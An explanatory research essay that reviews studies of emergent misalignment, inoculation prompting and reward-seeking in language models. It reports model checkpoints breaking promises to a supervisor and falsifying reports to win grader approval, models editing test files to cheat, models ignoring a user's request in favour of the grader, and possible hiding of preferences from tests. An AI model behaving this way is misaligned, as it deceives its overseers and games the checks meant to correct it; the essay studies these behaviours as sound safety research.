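In the last experiment, 90 training answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90. Training with an inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, reduced this to 1% or less in most runs. But when Dubiński and colleagues used the prompt again in testing, the rate was nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character also made it give its name as Hitler at a substantial rate in some runs.

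That last result is hard to explain if the model had learned only what the instruction means. A model that responds to cues would make this mistake because the two instructions share most of their words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that, with an invented word as the cue, negated prompts often still elicited misbehaviour. Shared words are only part of the explanation, however. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that suppressed behaviour returns most when a prompt puts the network into an internal state close to its state during training, and that this closeness predicts the return better than similarity of wording or meaning does.

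These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers that another model had written. When GPT-4.1 trained instead on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training on answers that included written reasoning also helped. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own outputs and reasoned throughout, which may partly explain why inoculation worked so well for them. They also tested without the inoculation prompt, so their 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment does not measure how much would return if the prompt were used again.

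### A character or a set of features

The behaviour may spread to unrelated contexts because fine-tuning made the model more like the kind of character who would write the fine-tuning answers. Or it may spread because fine-tuning strengthened features that had occurred together in earlier data, without the model representing a common cause for them.

There is good evidence that features related to character are involved. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found several "misaligned persona" features inside GPT-4o, one of which could be used to increase or reduce the effect. Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning, by running identical answers through the model after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a careful one and recording how the internal activity differed. Removing those differences throughout fine-tuning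 on bad advice lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left 27.5%. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the removal also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on, so it may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad adviser at all.

A model must have learned such features from patterns in earlier data, so finding them does not show whether it tracks causes or correlates. It can learn that sarcasm, cruelty and sabotage occur together without treating them as effects of one character.

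*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to their training data. If fine-tuning had given the models a single new character, harm should also have appeared fairly evenly wherever there was an opportunity to misbehave. The study measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and the harm scores of the answers averaged −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same, cut the misalignment rate by about half.

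How far misalignment spreads also depends more on the kind of request than on its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment learned from medical advice, for example, carries over better to financial advice than to medical summaries. They got the same result in an artificial language where "aligned" and "misaligned" were arbitrary labels for two ways of answering. Behaviour can therefore spread broadly without a malicious character, though the small model in that experiment could have learned a general switch between the two ways of answering.

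Other results are evidence against explaining emergent misalignment by co-occurrence of content alone. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features to human-written documents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) varied only how harmful answers in a model's prompt were presented. Presenting them as examples of how to respond, rather than as evidence about somebody else, raised broad misalignment by 30.0 points for financial advice and 31.6 for sports.

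The best explanation is probably that fine-tuning strengthens existing features that describe a kind of speaker, and does so most in contexts that resemble the training data. This is closer to a covariational account than to one in which the model adopts a new character, but the features include information about who is speaking and why. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the spread to unrelated contexts as contested.

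### Giving the reason afterwards

The teaching control cannot separate the two accounts, because the training prompts included the reason for the insecure code, which could have acted as either an explanation or a competing cue. A better experiment would give the reason only after this training. Researchers could fine-tune a model on unrequested insecure code until it gives misaligned answers, then train it on documents stating that a security course had requested those programs. The documents would contain no code, advice or examples of good behaviour.

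If the model had attributed the code to a malicious character, learning where the programs came from should weaken that attribution and make misaligned answers rarer. If training had only strengthened a set of features, the new information should make little difference. This is the same logic as backward blocking, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce. A control group would need documents giving an irrelevant fact about the programs, because almost any harmless training might reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples, and Askin and colleagues found that the examples did not have to match the original task.

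No one appears to have run this experiment. Tan and colleagues came closest by changing what an instruction meant to the model before they used it. They first taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, while "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. An association learned only from examples can therefore be enough for inoculation. However, both accounts predict this result, because the model learned the associations before the training that the names were meant to explain.

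## Language models that follow what they believe the grader rewards

Researchers have already used documents that state facts, without examples of behaviour, to look for another goal a model may have learned, which is to win its grader's approval. A grader is any process that scores a model's outputs, such as automatic tests during training, an evaluation afterwards or a monitor in everyday use.

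*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper measures this by changing those beliefs and observing how much the model's behaviour changes. A belief here is information in the model that can affect its outputs. Suppose a model writes tidy code because tidy code scored well in training. If it would still write tidy code after learning that the grader now prefers something else, it has a habit that earned reward in training, but it isn't seeking reward.

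The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Reward hacking is different, because a model could learn one narrow hack, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general tendency to work out what its grader rewards.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

If the developer wants honest answers and the grader rewards them, a model that follows the developer and a model that follows the grader will give the same honest answers, just as sun and shorts make the same predictions when they always occur together. Testing the models on more questions doesn't tell them apart, because an evaluation is also a grader. A reward-seeking model has a reason to be honest in any test it believes is checking for honesty.

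To test whether a model follows the grader or the developer, an experimenter has to make it believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. If the prompt states this, a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Many of the beliefs they wanted to instil were also implausible, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about which kind of loop to write, and a model might not believe them if it read them in a prompt.

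A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to detect the belief. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Changing a belief by fine-tuning

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test began. Their method has four steps:

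1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite.
2. Have a language model expand each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
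4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they write code in each way.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference. Otherwise the model could simply imitate the behaviour it had read about.

If R is the share of answers with a given feature, the result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit R(grader for, other against) − logit R(grader against, other for), where logit R = log( R / (1 − R) )

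A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Log-odds make it easier to compare features that were initially rare, common or evenly split.

An earlier version of the experiment described only one authority at a time, and it failed. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law and wrote list comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed their code by roughly the same amount, whichever authority the documents described.

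A simple model shows why setting two authorities against each other solves this problem. Suppose the log-odds of a feature are

a × (grader's preference) + b × (developer's preference)

where each preference is +1 for the feature or −1 against it. If the documents describe only one authority and the model infers that the other agrees, reversing the described preference changes the log-odds by 2a + 2b. If the documents put the two in conflict, reversing both preferences changes the log-odds by 2a − 2b.

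| Model | a | b | Change with one authority described | Gap with authorities in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Follows the developer | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 |

The gap can therefore grow either because the grader has more influence on the model or because the other authority has less.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three. Even so, the error means that changes in the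 gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

### A broken promise

Højmark and colleagues then examined checkpoints of o3, copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot complete its coding assignment without it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition. The gap is calculated from these rates.

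| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Training on documents in which the leadership demanded honesty barely changed that rate, but training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty reduced it to nearly zero. The checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would score well. In one transcript, it recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests did not pass, and decided to make the promise and break it.

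The documents also had side effects. The early checkpoint's rate of broken promises fell well below its starting level in both conditions, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies removes any side effect they share, but it wouldn't remove one that depends on which authority the documents connect with honesty. On a second task, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and much larger for the late one.

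### Quotation marks and loops

A model may have many reasons to be honest or dishonest, which makes honesty difficult to use in this kind of test. Højmark and colleagues therefore also used three choices of coding style with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when one occurs. They compared every pair of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. Testing the six pairs on three style choices, in two directions, required 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints.

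Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities, which served as controls, changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, since that should have widened the control gaps too.

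Because the measure is relative, a growing gap between the grader and users could mean that users had lost influence. But the grader also gained influence relative to European law, which the researchers had included because they expected it to have little influence on code to begin with. The simplest explanation of the whole pattern is that the grader's own influence increased.

The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on the task with the promise. The evidence was mixed on two of the other sets of tasks, and the gap may not have grown at all for some pairs of authorities. One possible reason is that models recalled the documents less often in those settings. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not recall the new belief.

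### Models that had learned to cheat

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues did not help train these models, so they provided an independent check. If learning to cheat makes a model more attentive to its grader in general, the gap should widen even for harmless style choices.

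| Model | Average shift towards the grader, original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

These figures are for list comprehensions in short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing authorities. For the other features and tasks, the shift was also generally larger after cheating, with some exceptions for Kimi K2.5 on the task with the promise. Redwood's researchers had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 did.

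The documents never mentioned test files, so a habit of editing them cannot explain why the models changed their loops. The result fits other evidence that learning to exploit a reward affects behaviour well beyond the exploit, an effect that inoculation prompting can reduce. It is also hard to explain if learning only strengthens rewarded features. Neither copy received a reward for list comprehensions during fine-tuning on the documents, and both read about the same two styles and the same two authorities. Their documents differed in which authority preferred which style, so the model must have connected the description of a grader with the task it was given.

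That does not show that the model has an explicit goal of pleasing its grader. Reinforcement learning might instead have made any information about grading more prominent to the model, much as an associative learner responds more strongly to a salient cue. The definition of reward-seeking includes both possibilities.

### A proxy that adapts to each environment

Varying the coin's position in training could stop agents in *CoinRun* from relying on the end wall, because the wall is a fixed cue. But an agent that pursued whatever earned reward in its current level would have gone to the coin wherever it was, so training would have had no error to correct.

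A language model can do something similar if it can work out how each task is scored. In a programming task it may look for the tests, and in a mathematics problem it may consider how the answer key will write the answer. In one example from the o3 run, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. Varied training makes a fixed cue unreliable by including environments where the cue does not predict the reward. No training environment can do this for the grader's verdict, because the verdict determines the reward.

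This reverses the usual relation between causes and proxies. The grader's verdict is a more direct cause of reward than doing what the developer intended, which raises the reward only if the grader recognises it. The verdict's relation to reward is also more stable across environments. A method that kept only the relations that hold in every training environment would keep the link between the grader's approval and high reward, but might discard the link between meeting the developer's wishes and high reward, because graders sometimes make mistakes. When they do, a reward-seeking model that anticipates the mistake, as the evaluation simulator of Friedl and colleagues would, earns more reward than a model that does what its developer wanted.

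A reward-seeking model loses reward when it is wrong about the grader, but the simplest correction is a more accurate belief about the grader, which leaves the model's goal unchanged. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour could therefore teach such a model what its grader rewards in the training settings and little else.

### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

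That argument explains why varied training may fail to remove reward-seeking. Another line of theory suggests that variety can also encourage it. The starting point is a formula for how common a trait becomes, where a trait is any property that some of a model's outputs have and others lack. Suppose a small training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by

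change in share = η × covariance of trait and reward = η × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where η is the size of the step and p is the current share. If 10% of outputs have the trait and they earn 0.1 more reward on average, the change is 0.009η. At a share of 50%, it is 0.025η. If no output has the trait, the change is zero however useful the trait would be.

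This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested it on a small artificial policy, in which a hidden quality determined the reward and a separate trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, closely matching the equation's prediction. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread a correlate of success along with its cause.

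The formula is also based on covariance, but it describes the training process, not the resulting policy. A process that follows covariance can still select a policy that models its grader if outputs based on that model tend to score well. Similarly, an account of behavioural selection from Redwood Research predicts that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that the pattern's likelihood before training also matters.

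Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Its measurements are meant to help researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*. Puria (2026) restates its assumptions in *Puria's Shortform*. In each type of task, a model may act on any of several motivations. When the resulting behaviour earns a high reward, the model gets better at that behaviour and becomes more likely to act on that motivation instead of the others. Both effects carry over to other tasks, and do so more strongly when the tasks are more similar.

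To see why the variety of environments matters under these assumptions, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, divided equally among some number of environments. At first, the model acts on its beliefs about the grader in 1% of attempts and on a habit specific to the environment in the other 99%. Practice with a habit helps only in its own environment, while practice at working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them.

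| Number of environments | Attempts that build each local habit | Attempts that build reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 10 | 990 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 100 |

If the strategy with more practice earns more reward, training favours the local habits below 99 environments and reward-seeking above 99. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead, the threshold rises to 999 environments. A strategy that starts out ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many environments for training to favour it. *Physics of RL* finds a relation of this general kind, with a boundary that is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

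The table leaves out a lot, including that a strategy gets more practice as it becomes more common. More importantly, it leaves out other strategies that work across tasks as reward-seeking does, such as careful reasoning and following the developer's intentions. Training on varied tasks favours all three over habits that work only on some tasks, but it doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over following the developer's intentions. Which of those two it favours depends on how often graders reward something the developer didn't want, and on which strategy the model was more inclined to use before training.

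Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training would favour about equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. It suggests that inoculation prompting could help well-intentioned models score nearly as highly as models with these motivations.

The o3 results are only loosely consistent with the hypothesis about variety. Reward-seeking grew as training continued in a single run of one family of models, whereas the hypothesis is about the difference between more and less varied training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments and apply the contrasting documents to each.

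### From checkpoints to released models

OpenAI never released the checkpoints in this study. They had no safety training, which makes them useful for studying what reinforcement learning does on its own, but the 87% figure does not estimate how often any public model breaks a promise. Most of the tasks were also short programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

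Newer models also show signs of this tendency during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second finding is stronger evidence because a monitor could detect information that the model does not use.

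Some released models now rarely cheat on at least one test. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited loopholes in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but above 10% for several other companies' models. Low rates are good news about cheating but provide little evidence about whether a model seeks reward, because a model that expects its grader to punish cheating has a reason not to cheat.

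Fine-tuning released models on contrasting documents could address that question, provided that it changes only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare their fine-tuned models with the originals on unrelated prompts. They also warn that a more capable model might notice that the belief was implanted and hide the preferences that the test is meant to reveal.
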